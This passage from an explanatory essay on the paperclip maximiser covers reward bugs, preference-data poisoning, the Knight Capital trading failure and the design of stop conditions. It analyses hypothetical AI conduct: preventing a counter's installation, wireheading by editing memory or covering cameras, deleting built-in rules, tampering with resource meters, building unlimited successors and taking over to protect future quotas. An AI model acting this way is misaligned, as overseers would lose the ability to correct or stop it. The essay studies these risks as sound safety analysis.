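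training score = rating − β × drift

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole score also rewards drift:

−rating + β × drift

But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well. For the drift term the two reversals cancelled out, and the model trained on this:

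−rating − β × drift

The model now aimed for the lowest ratings it could get while still writing natural English. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

The calculation below uses invented figures, with β set to 0.5, to show why the result was fluent. If training works perfectly, the new share of each kind of text is proportional to its old share multiplied by e^(rating/β). The bug in effect changes the sign of the rating.

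| Kind of text | Original share | Rating | Share after correct training | Share after the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 99% | 1 | Almost 100% | 3% |
| Explicit | 1% | −3 | 1 in 300,000 | 97% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | −3 | Less than 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same bad rating, but the original model hardly ever wrote gibberish, and the penalty kept it rare. The penalty preserved good English as intended, even though the system was being optimised for the wrong aim.

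The accident answers Bensinger's question for one real system. A single bug made the system's aim about as bad as possible by the raters' standard but left its skill intact. This weakens the claim that faulty software fails to do its job, but less than it first seems to. The researchers found the outcome remarkable and said that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. The system produced something worse than incoherent text only because there was a second reversal in the right place.

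The failure also had little to do with a stop condition. Training ended when it should have, and the model wrote short passages and stopped. Limiting the amount of text would have produced fewer passages, but each would still have been the opposite of what the researchers wanted. They did wish for a way to interrupt the training, and suggested that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to halt a production line, would have let any rater do so.

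Pinker could fairly cite this case as evidence that capable people would limit their system. The team discovered the fault at the end of training and lost little more than the run itself. Their safeguard was to check the output before relying on it, which worked because the output was so obviously wrong.

A model can learn reversed preferences from mislabelled training data, even if its code has no bugs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe reversed labels, which record the worse of two answers as the better one, as ubiquitous in human feedback. They propose a training method that estimates how likely each label is to have been reversed. Scattered errors mostly make the data noisier, but a consistent pattern of errors can do more. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers further trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers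 from a single subject area, with the harmful answer marked as better. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other areas that the new data didn't cover. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from.

The experiment bears directly on Kruel's idea that a badly specified goal would leave an AI unable to function. The damaged model still ranked answers, and its errors were consistent enough to carry over to subjects not covered in the new training. However, the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and a reward model only scores answers, so the experiment is very different from a machine seizing steel.

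### A lost stop condition

The best-documented example of an actual missing stop condition is a program at Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 the program began sending orders and didn't stop when it should have. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

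Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones where necessary and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once handled some of this work. It contained a counter that added up the shares already traded and made the program stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

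For seven years this did no harm, because nothing used the old function. In July 2012, Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new software used a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

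When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent out orders in rapid succession with no counter to stop it when a customer's order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not send this information to Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, the program made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 per order. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies, and Knight lost over $460 million.

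This case is the best support for the runaway-program objection. One missing check can cause unlimited activity, and explaining that activity doesn't require assuming that the program wanted anything.

The Knight case fits less well with the idea that faulty software usually fails to do its job. The program failed Knight and its customers, but it was as good as ever at sending orders and getting them filled, which is why the loss was so large. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% and Knight's unintended trades made up over half of the volume. A fault that had also broken the connection to the exchanges would have cost Knight very little. The case shows that a single fault can remove a limit and leave everything else running at full speed. One case isn't enough to establish how common such faults are, so faulty software may still usually fail to do its job.

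The Knight case counts most against the claim that able people would limit what they build. Kruel was right that a limit can be easy to write, since Knight's programmers had written this one, but they then lost it without noticing. Knight had other limits, including a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but it hadn't connected that ceiling to anything that could block orders. It relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

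One of the staff's attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running the old code as well.

Knight's failure did not require stupidity on a grand scale, which Pinker thinks the paperclip story needs. According to the SEC, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented it. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It responded with changes meant to prevent that particular error. A federal rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under that rule.

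A team building a superintelligence might take much more care than a stockbroker installing an update, particularly if it believed the world was at stake. Its task would also be harder, because a superintelligence could plan and resist correction, which Knight's program could not. Knight's program didn't look for more money as the losses grew, disguise its trades or try to stay connected to the market. The fault lasted for 45 minutes because people didn't understand it, and putting the counter back would have made the program stop at the right number. A paperclip maximiser that learned of a plan to install a counter would predict that the counter would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to prevent the installation.

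## Is it an agent or a machine out of order?

People who call the paperclip maximiser a runaway program usually mean that it is a broken machine and therefore not an agent. To see whether it could be both, we need a way to tell whether a machine is pursuing a result or only repeating an action.

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round, fires at anything that registers as blue enough, and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

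Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this one ignores it and fires through the hologram every time it visits. If somebody covers the camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and it starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built it, who perhaps wanted to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

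Making the robot more intelligent wouldn't necessarily change this. Alexander imagines giving it a human-level mind in a side module that has no access to the robot's program. The robot would then understand exactly how the projector works, but it would still shoot at the hologram because that knowledge wouldn't affect what it does.

In the LessWrong exchange that followed Bensinger's reply to Kruel, another user compared two machines, A and B, that go around painting everything blue. Somebody installs a button that alters every human brain so that everything looks blue. A presses the button and stops painting, while B ignores it and goes on. If A keeps finding whichever action makes the most things look blue to people, it is reasonable to say that A is pursuing that result, whereas B just paints.

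We can tell an agent from a machine out of order by changing the circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes to reach the same result. Knight's trading program was like a machine out of order, since it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The paperclip maximiser is like an agent. If it learned that a rival factory could make more paperclips from the same steel, it would shut down its own machines and hand over the steel. Unlike a runaway program, it can stop any particular activity, and does so whenever stopping leads to more paperclips.

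The test can mislead. One of Alexander's readers imagined a robot that plans, but pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It would behave just like the original robot, so a machine may fail the test because its picture of the world is poor, even though it has a goal. A machine may also pass a few tests because its designers foresaw them.

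Varied and unexpected changes therefore give better evidence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for this. It shows that, for simple decision problems and under several assumptions, if a system keeps choosing well as its surroundings change, we can reconstruct an approximate map of what causes what from its choices alone. The map is exact if the choices are perfect. In simulations, the method still recovered the causes accurately when the agents made fairly large mistakes. A machine that passed many such tests must have learned a lot about how its surroundings work, whether or not we call it an agent.

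### Do volcanoes have goals?

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an account of when to say that something has goals. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in enough detail, really has beliefs and desires.

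That seems to count far too many things as agents. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could describe it as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Volcanoes raised the same problem for Bensinger's broad definition of a goal.

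Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay where it was, so attributing desires to it adds nothing to our predictions. Yudkowsky's test for whether a thing has preferences is much the same, and both count against attributing goals to volcanoes. With people, the intentional stance does far better than any practical alternative. If a woman on the telephone asks her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home for dinner, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who used only physics would have to track countless particles to predict the same thing. Dennett says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective".

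A machine isn't necessarily an agent just because its behaviour fits some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that if a machine always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs and outputs, there is some environment and some standard of success for which its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The blue-minimising robot, for example, is unbeatable at firing at whatever its camera registers as blue. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate agents from other things just by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

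A better question is whether the goal is shorter to describe than the mechanism. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They start with even odds and give shorter descriptions more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. If a goal takes 20 bits to describe and a mechanism takes 30, and both predict the behaviour equally well, the odds favour the goal by 1,024 to one.

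They apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain why the stone's path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the part of AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

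Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude the thermostat. He says we should talk of wants only when they unite behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If a sea creature brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can explain what it does by the chemical and the movement alone. But an animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells, so we can predict only that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*. The paperclip maximiser easily meets Bennett's condition, because buying steel, rewriting software and reassuring its owners have little in common except that each leads to more paperclips.

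### Whose goal is it?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the painters' test into a formal definition. In their account, an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently, provided it could learn of the difference. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the left or right square and ice on the floor that may make it slip the wrong way. These are its chances of reaching the cheese:

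| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance that the mouse ends up where it aims | Chance of success if it aims left | Chance of success if it aims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 25% | 70% | 30% |

In the first row, the mouse should aim right. It should switch if someone moves the cheese, as in the second row. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from where it aims, as in the third row, even though the cheese hasn't moved. A mouse that learned to make both changes would be an agent. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe does nothing different if the pipe gets wider.

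Thermostats fail this test too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but the policy it produces generally doesn't once training has finished.

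Kenton and colleagues' definition can disagree with Orseau and colleagues' test of description length. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's move-choosing network would keep choosing moves that gain territory until somebody retrained it. So Kenton and colleagues have good reason not to treat the network as an agent. Orseau and colleagues have good reason to treat it as one, though both groups would expect it to play ordinary Go very well.

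The runaway-program objection is strongest when the goal belongs only to the machine's makers. The blue-minimising robot and Knight's program did what people wanted badly, and neither could detect or correct the mismatch between what it did and what they wanted. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would keep adapting long after its makers had left.

### Sarma's case against calling optimisers agents

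Sarma (2026) makes a more ambitious argument in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a paper about language models that doesn't mention paperclips. Sarma argues that a system whose every step comes from maximising a score can't be an agent, however sophisticated it becomes. Sarma thinks an agent must be able to follow norms, such as not asserting things without evidence, and that this requires two things a pure optimiser lacks.

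One is *incommensurability*, the system's ability to hold certain boundaries that it won't trade for anything. The other is an alarm that suspends activity when the system is about to cross one of those boundaries. Sarma says the alarm must work from outside the reasoning it interrupts. If the alarm were more reasoning, the fault it was meant to detect could disable it too, and checking it would require another alarm, and so on without end. Sarma compares it to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its main program hangs.

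An optimiser scores everything on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, it will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also can't stop on the grounds that an action is forbidden. It treats a forbidden action as an option with a low score and moves on to a better one. Sarma concludes that an optimiser is an instrument rather than an agent.

The paperclip maximiser fits this description well, because it would trade anything for enough paperclips. So it isn't an agent by Sarma's definition. But Sarma doesn't think that such a system is out of order either. In a 2023 court case, lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking it to confirm that they were real. Sarma says that ChatGPT had "correctly optimized" rather than malfunctioned, and that the lawyers' mistake was to treat it as a witness.

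Sarma's definition of agency is also much stricter than the ordinary one. Most people would say that a man who would betray anyone for enough money is an agent, and a dangerous one. Sarma would reply that the man could stop himself but doesn't, whereas an optimiser never could. However, Sarma says that outside observation can show that this ability is absent but can't prove that it is present. The man's betrayals therefore count as lapses, while similar behaviour by a machine counts as evidence that it lacks the ability. This difference in treatment needs support from something other than the behaviour itself.

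Another difficulty is that the alarm must detect violations of norms without reasoning, yet Sarma says that norms, unlike rules, apply in situations that no list could foresee. A reflex can respond to heat, but it is hard to see how one could recognise that a legal argument lacks evidence. If recognising that takes judgement, the alarm can go wrong in the same way as the reasoning it is supposed to check.

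Sarma may also be too quick to say that no optimiser can hold a boundary. A designer could make an AI reject every plan that kills someone and compare paperclips only among the rest, so that no number of paperclips would justify a death. Sarma answers that rankings like this contain a threshold at which the system stops pursuing the more important value, and that the threshold shows what the system would trade that value for. A yes-or-no rule would need no threshold if the AI knew what its plans would do. In practice every plan carries some risk of killing someone, so the AI would have to choose the safest plan every time or treat some level of risk as low enough. Sarma is partly right in that case. But a human pilot who takes off also accepts a small risk of killing people, and Sarma uses pilots as an example of agents.

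### Do trained language models maximise anything?

The paperclip maximiser is a maximiser by definition. It is much less certain that language models are maximisers too. Sarma claims they are, because people train them to score highly on a measure of human approval.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that taking the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, is only one way to pick. Software often draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Sarma acknowledges this, and answers that picking a low-scoring token by chance is not the same as stopping because a norm forbids going on. That is true, but it doesn't show that the system is maximising anything.

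Even greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable sequence. Suppose a sentence can begin with "Perhaps", at 60%, or "Yes", at 40%. After "Perhaps", two endings are equally likely, so each complete sentence has a probability of 30%. After "Yes", one ending has a probability of 90%, which gives that sentence 36%. Greedy decoding picks "Perhaps" because it is the more probable first word, so it doesn't produce the most probable sentence.

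Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with rewards may not pursue reward. The paper deals mainly with a common family of training methods. He imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training gave it habits to do with rubbish rather than a wish for button presses, so it may have no reason to seize the button. Turner allows that some systems could come to value reward, but doesn't expect it to be their main goal.

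Turner supports his view with the same comparison to evolution that Yudkowsky uses. Sarma defends human agency with a very similar argument, that evolution shaped our minds by optimising for fitness but the mechanisms it produced work by their own logic. If that is true of people, we can't infer that a language model maximises its training score just because that score shaped it. Sarma would need evidence about what happens inside the model when it runs.

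Some trained models behave like maximisers, at least in small tasks. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and compared their choices with those of four known algorithms. Models rewarded only for the final outcome behaved most like an optimal planner that looks ahead, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like an algorithm that considers one step at a time. Whether a model acts like a maximiser therefore depends partly on how people train it. Researchers have to test each model to find out, although Sarma treats such behaviour as a mathematical consequence of optimisation.

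### A failed product that can still plan

A machine is a failure if it doesn't do what its makers wanted, but whether it is an agent depends on how it chooses what to do, so it can be both. A company that hires an embezzler as its accountant has made a bad mistake, but the embezzler can still plan carefully. The paperclip maximiser is likewise a disastrous product for its owners and very good at getting paperclips.

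Deciding whether a machine is an agent also doesn't settle how much harm it could do. Volcanoes have no goals, yet they have killed thousands of people. In a crowd of people wearing blue shirts, the blue-minimising robot would be far more dangerous than a brilliant planner that could only move chess pieces. The harm depends on what the machine has the power to affect, what it does with that power and how well it copes when people try to stop it.

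The difference between the painters matters most when somebody tries to stop them. Locking the door or taking away the paint may be enough to stop B from painting a room, but A would look for a window, another supply of paint or a button that makes painting unnecessary. Even if Sarma persuaded everyone that A was only an instrument, they would still have to plan for the ways it might get around their attempts to stop it.

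## What happens when a stop condition is written in?

The factory's owners could ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Their AI would then have a *bounded goal*, one limited in amount, time or resources. Suppose it scores 1 for making the right number and 0 otherwise. It would gain nothing by making another paperclip, so people might expect it to stop once it reached that number.

Bostrom doubts that a stop condition would make the AI stop, because it could go on checking its work endlessly, which is called *over-verification*. In his 2012 paper, the goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once the AI has made them, it could use spare resources to test whether they all meet the specification, correct any faults, and test again. Each round would be worth less than the one before, but a maximiser would carry on as long as no other action scored higher. In his 2014 book, the AI has to make exactly one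 million. Bostrom points out that it may always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. To reduce that probability, it could build more sensors and computers, so even a modest order might end with people losing the planet.

Bostrom qualified both versions. In 2012, he said the AI could seek unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost" in doing so. In 2014, he wrote only that continuing would "quite possibly" always score higher than halting.

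### How much is another check worth?

Checking raises the AI's expected score only because the AI can fix the faults it finds. The check itself doesn't improve the paperclips, and it may lower the AI's confidence by revealing a fault.

Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and that each check lets it find and repair nine out of ten remaining faults. The first check cuts the chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.0001. Since success is worth 1, the check is worth 0.0009.

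| Check | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Second | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

If each check carries a penalty of more than 0.0009 on the same scale, the AI makes none. If the penalty is 0.00001, the AI makes two and stops, because the third would gain less than its penalty. With no penalty, the AI never stops checking. But all the checks together, however many it makes, gain less than 0.001. The AI would be turning the planet into inspection equipment for less than a thousandth of the value of the original task, and almost anything else it cared about would outweigh that.

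People don't count their paperclips for ever, partly because they care about other things, such as getting home on time. Giving an AI more goals might not help, though. An AI that wanted only an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch could still spend the Earth's resources on making sure that none of them was fake. It needs a goal that it would achieve less fully if it used up resources.

The wording also matters. If the AI has to make *at least* 32 good paperclips, it can make spares in case some are faulty. Suppose each paperclip has a 1% chance of a fault. A batch of 32 has only a 72.5% chance of being faultless, but a batch of 35 has a 99.96% chance of including at least 32 good ones. If steel were free, the AI would keep adding spares for the same reason it would keep checking. Asking for *exactly* 32 rules out spares, but then the AI also has to check that it hasn't made too many.

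One LessWrong user objected that an AI looking at a table of paperclips would soon be less unsure of what it was seeing than of what its owner meant by "paperclip", and that any half-decent system would ask. Another user replied that it would ask and then keep checking. Asking is a good way to settle one doubt, but an AI with nothing else to do will still have other doubts to check.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the problem with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. Soares imagines the broom running a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. Another pail can still raise the expected score even though the program earns nothing extra for extra pails. If the program puts the chance that the cauldron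 is full at 99.9%, another pail could raise that chance slightly, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean a little above the brim.

The flood also depends on Mickey's second mistake, leaving everything else he cares about out of the scoring rule. If the broom had lost points for a wet floor, it would have had a reason to put the pail down. Soares adds that a large system with a limited main goal may still contain parts with open-ended aims, such as a process that tries to make the best possible use of memory. Designers who don't know about those parts can't rely on the main goal to keep the system within limits.

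### A rule in the program, or in the goal?

In 2013, a LessWrong user posed a puzzle based on Bostrom's 32 paperclips. Suppose the designers change the goal to making 32 paperclips with a probability of at least 99.9%. The AI can't be completely certain that it is 99.9% certain, so it seems it would have to check its own confidence, then check that check, and so on without end. Yet programmers can write programs that stop at a threshold, so something must be wrong with the argument.

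The answer is that the AI can *be* 99.9% certain without *knowing* that it is. Designers can add a line to the main loop, the set of instructions that the program repeats:

if P(success) > 0.999, stop

The computer compares a stored number with 0.999 and ends the program when the number reaches that threshold. This doesn't require certainty, just as a fuse needs only a strong enough current to melt.

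If the threshold is instead part of the goal, the AI scores a point for being 99.9% sure, so its own confidence becomes a target that it may try to make certain of reaching. One reader of the puzzle also warned that the AI might find it easier to change its beliefs than to make good paperclips. For example, it could edit its memory or cover a camera that might reveal a fault. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals pressed levers to stimulate their own brains through wires.

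Wanting to be sure doesn't satisfy a stop rule written into the loop, but the AI might try to get rid of the rule. An AI that doesn't know about the rule can't plan around it. One that knows about it but can't edit its own code might put off the count that would take its confidence past 99.9%, or build another machine to keep checking after it stops. The reader who discussed wireheading expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code would remove the rule, because it would see that it could score higher without it.

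The AI would have a reason to remove the rule, but it would gain very little. The rule stops it once its chance of success passes 99.9%, so removing the rule could add at most 0.1 percentage points. If removing it carried more than about a 0.1% risk that the AI's owners would notice and cancel the job, the AI would do better to leave the rule alone.

The same kind of rule is much weaker when the goal has no limit. In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, one user imagined a paperclip maximiser with a built-in rule against making more than 10,000 paperclips a day. It might delete the rule, build other maximisers without one, or make giant paperclips that later break up into millions of small ones. It might also attach a motor to the Earth and spin it so fast that a day lasted a fraction of a second. If the AI could otherwise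 make a billion paperclips a day, obeying would cut its output by 99.999%, so it would take almost any risk to escape the rule.

Another user compared such a rule to a tax. A businessman who wants only money pays what the law requires and looks for a tax haven, but he wouldn't look for one if he also wanted his country to have the money. By this reasoning, designers should build a limit on output into the AI's goal, so that the AI gains nothing by getting round it. The puzzle suggests that they should build the limit on checking into the loop, where the AI can't meet it by deceiving itself.

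### Charging for resources

Designers could also penalise the AI for the resources it uses, including time. Several people who tried the 2013 puzzle proposed versions of this, such as telling the AI to make 32 paperclips and halt as quickly as possible. The AI would then check its work only while another check was worth the delay.

Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent, and it loses 0.0001 for every hour it runs. Once it is 99.9% sure of success, it can gain at most 0.001 more, so it will never plan more than ten further hours of checking. The penalty also limits the whole job to 10,000 hours, because a longer run would lose more than success is worth. Such a penalty works much better with a bounded goal, because an unbounded maximiser can outweigh any fixed penalty by making enough paperclips and so has no such limit.

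The designers still have to choose the size of the time penalty. If the AI lost 2 points an hour and the job took an hour, it would do best to halt at once without making anything. If the penalty were too small, it could keep checking for years. It is safer to start with a high penalty, because the designers can lower it after a disappointing trial.

Deciding what counts as use is harder. The AI might build a second machine whose resource use isn't counted, or persuade people to do the checking for it. Penalising only net energy use leaves a different gap. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a "cheap lunch", a plan that needs some resources at first but has no permanent cost. Its example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Under a net measure, the AI could cover a desert with panels and incur no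 penalty.

A user in the 2011 discussion raised a more basic objection. If the AI may use only a certain amount of energy, it has to know how near the limit it is, and it could spend unlimited energy finding out. Designers would then need a second limit on the energy spent checking the first, a third on the energy spent checking the second, and so on, in an "infinite tower of limits". This would be a serious problem if each limit covered only one activity. A single budget for all energy use, including measurement, avoids it because every check uses some of the budget. The AI could also leave a margin for error instead of measuring exactly.

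The meter is still a weak point, because an AI that lost points according to a number on a display would have a reason to change the display. It would gain less from this than an unbounded maximiser would, but making the meter harder to reach takes the designers little effort.

### Deadlines and quotas

A time limit can remove the value of checking altogether. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He says it has no need to make itself more intelligent, gather resources or use your atoms, because doing so would delay the milk.

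He is right about everything up to the delivery. But "as soon as possible" gives the AI a reason to hurry without defining when the job is over. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that the AI might bring the milk and then turn the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. It would have a reason to check, because if it had left the milk on the wrong doorstep, a late delivery would still score better than none.

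The same reply suggests asking for the milk within the next ten minutes. After that, the AI has either succeeded or failed, and checking again has no value because it can't repair a failure. An order to make a million paperclips today works the same way. *Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons, along with goals that take few resources to achieve, as ways to make large investments in infrastructure or intelligence less attractive. If the job ends at midnight, an AI has little use for a factory that takes a year to build.

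A deadline leaves two problems. First, the AI may suspect that its clock is fast and keep working in case there is still time. Second, every action scores the same after the deadline, so the AI has no reason to prefer stopping to continuing and might do anything. The designers need a line of code in the loop that shuts the AI down at the deadline. They can expect the AI to leave it in place, since removing it would gain the AI almost nothing.

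A deadline also doesn't make the AI careful beforehand. An AI may do a great deal of harm in ten minutes if that makes the milk slightly more certain to arrive. Its incentive is small, as with the extra checks, but an AI that cares about nothing but milk has little reason to avoid the harm.

The Effective Altruism Forum post also considers an AI that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year, and argues that it would not take over the Earth to check its count either. After thousands of recounts, the chance of a miscount would be tiny. Seizing the planet might provoke human resistance or an unforeseen geological disaster, and either could ruin the next year's production. Suppose a takeover would remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a miscount but carry a 1% risk of losing the next 100 years of production. If each year is worth 1, the takeover has an expected loss of 1 and an expected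 gain of one billionth.

This is a good answer to over-verification, but a yearly quota gives the AI a different reason to take control. It now has a future to protect. Suppose it expects to run for 100 years unless its owners close it down, and puts the chance of that at 1% a year, with the risk coming before each year's production. It can then expect to meet the quota about 63 times:

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8

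If a takeover would end that risk for good and had a 90% chance of success, the AI could expect to meet the quota 90 times. It would attempt the takeover as long as the chance of failure was below about 37%. A user in the 2011 LessWrong discussion reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. The user considered an AI that scored a point for each paperclip it made, up to ten a day, and saw no reason for it to cheat on the limit, but thought it would probably wipe out all life to protect its future production.

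Giving a separate order each year to an AI that shuts down when the year ends would avoid most of this problem, because the AI would gain nothing from next year's paperclips. Its goal would have to be limited to the current order, though, and not include pleasing whoever might place the next one.

### Settling for good enough

The AI described so far looks for the action with the highest expected score. A *satisficer* instead accepts any action whose expected result is good enough. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people usually find an acceptable answer and move on.

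*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 is 9. It doesn't need to raise that probability to 99% or make an eleventh paperclip.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser would do at least as well by the satisficer's own measure, unless others punished it for being one. Instead of working out a complicated plan for reaching its target, the satisficer could make one simple change to its code and leave the planning to the maximiser. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have very carefully ruled out this kind of self-modification.

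The clearest example comes from a reader of his post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is good enough. Before the toss, her prospects are therefore:

- as a satisficer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
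- as a maximiser, ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximiser meets her target, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss.

The example works only with a particular kind of satisficer and an unlucky choice of target. With a target of 8.5, Sally would have no reason to change her code. She could also keep it if she could choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it, since "turn down the first prize" is a plan that meets her target. Armstrong accepts this, but replies that a satisficer that chose whole plans would behave like a maximiser here. That is true whenever only the best plan meets the target, but when several plans do, the satisficer can still choose one that isn't the best.

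Other readers thought the argument depended on what "good enough" refers to. Armstrong's satisficer judges the *expected number* of paperclips, so it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million, because the expected number is ten. Most people would call that a terrible way to get nine paperclips, probably because they have in mind an AI that gets no credit beyond the ninth. That AI would reject the gamble, but it is a maximiser with a bounded goal, and it would have the same reason as any other maximiser to keep counting. Armstrong agreed that his critics' version was already a maximiser and considered the rest of the dispute a matter of words.

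The bigger problem for safety is that the definition doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose. Ordering wire and running the machines for an hour would meet the target, and so would seizing a steelworks. A satisficer might well prefer modest plans, because ambitious ones arouse opposition that could make them fail. But it might also build a powerful maximiser to do the job, and the maximiser could keep working after the satisficer's target was met. Designers therefore need a way of choosing among acceptable plans that favours the ordinary ones.

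### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a method called the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantiliser starts with a set of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* is 0.1), and picks one of those at random.

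*Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, even if they can't tell which one is rotten. A maximiser picks the apple that looks best, which may be the rotten one if rot happens to improve its appearance.

The safety guarantee follows from the way a quantiliser chooses. It discards the worst actions and shares their probability among those it keeps, so it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before:

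chance that the quantiliser takes an action ≤ ordinary chance ÷ q

If we multiply both sides by the harm each action does and add up over all actions, we get the same limit for harm:

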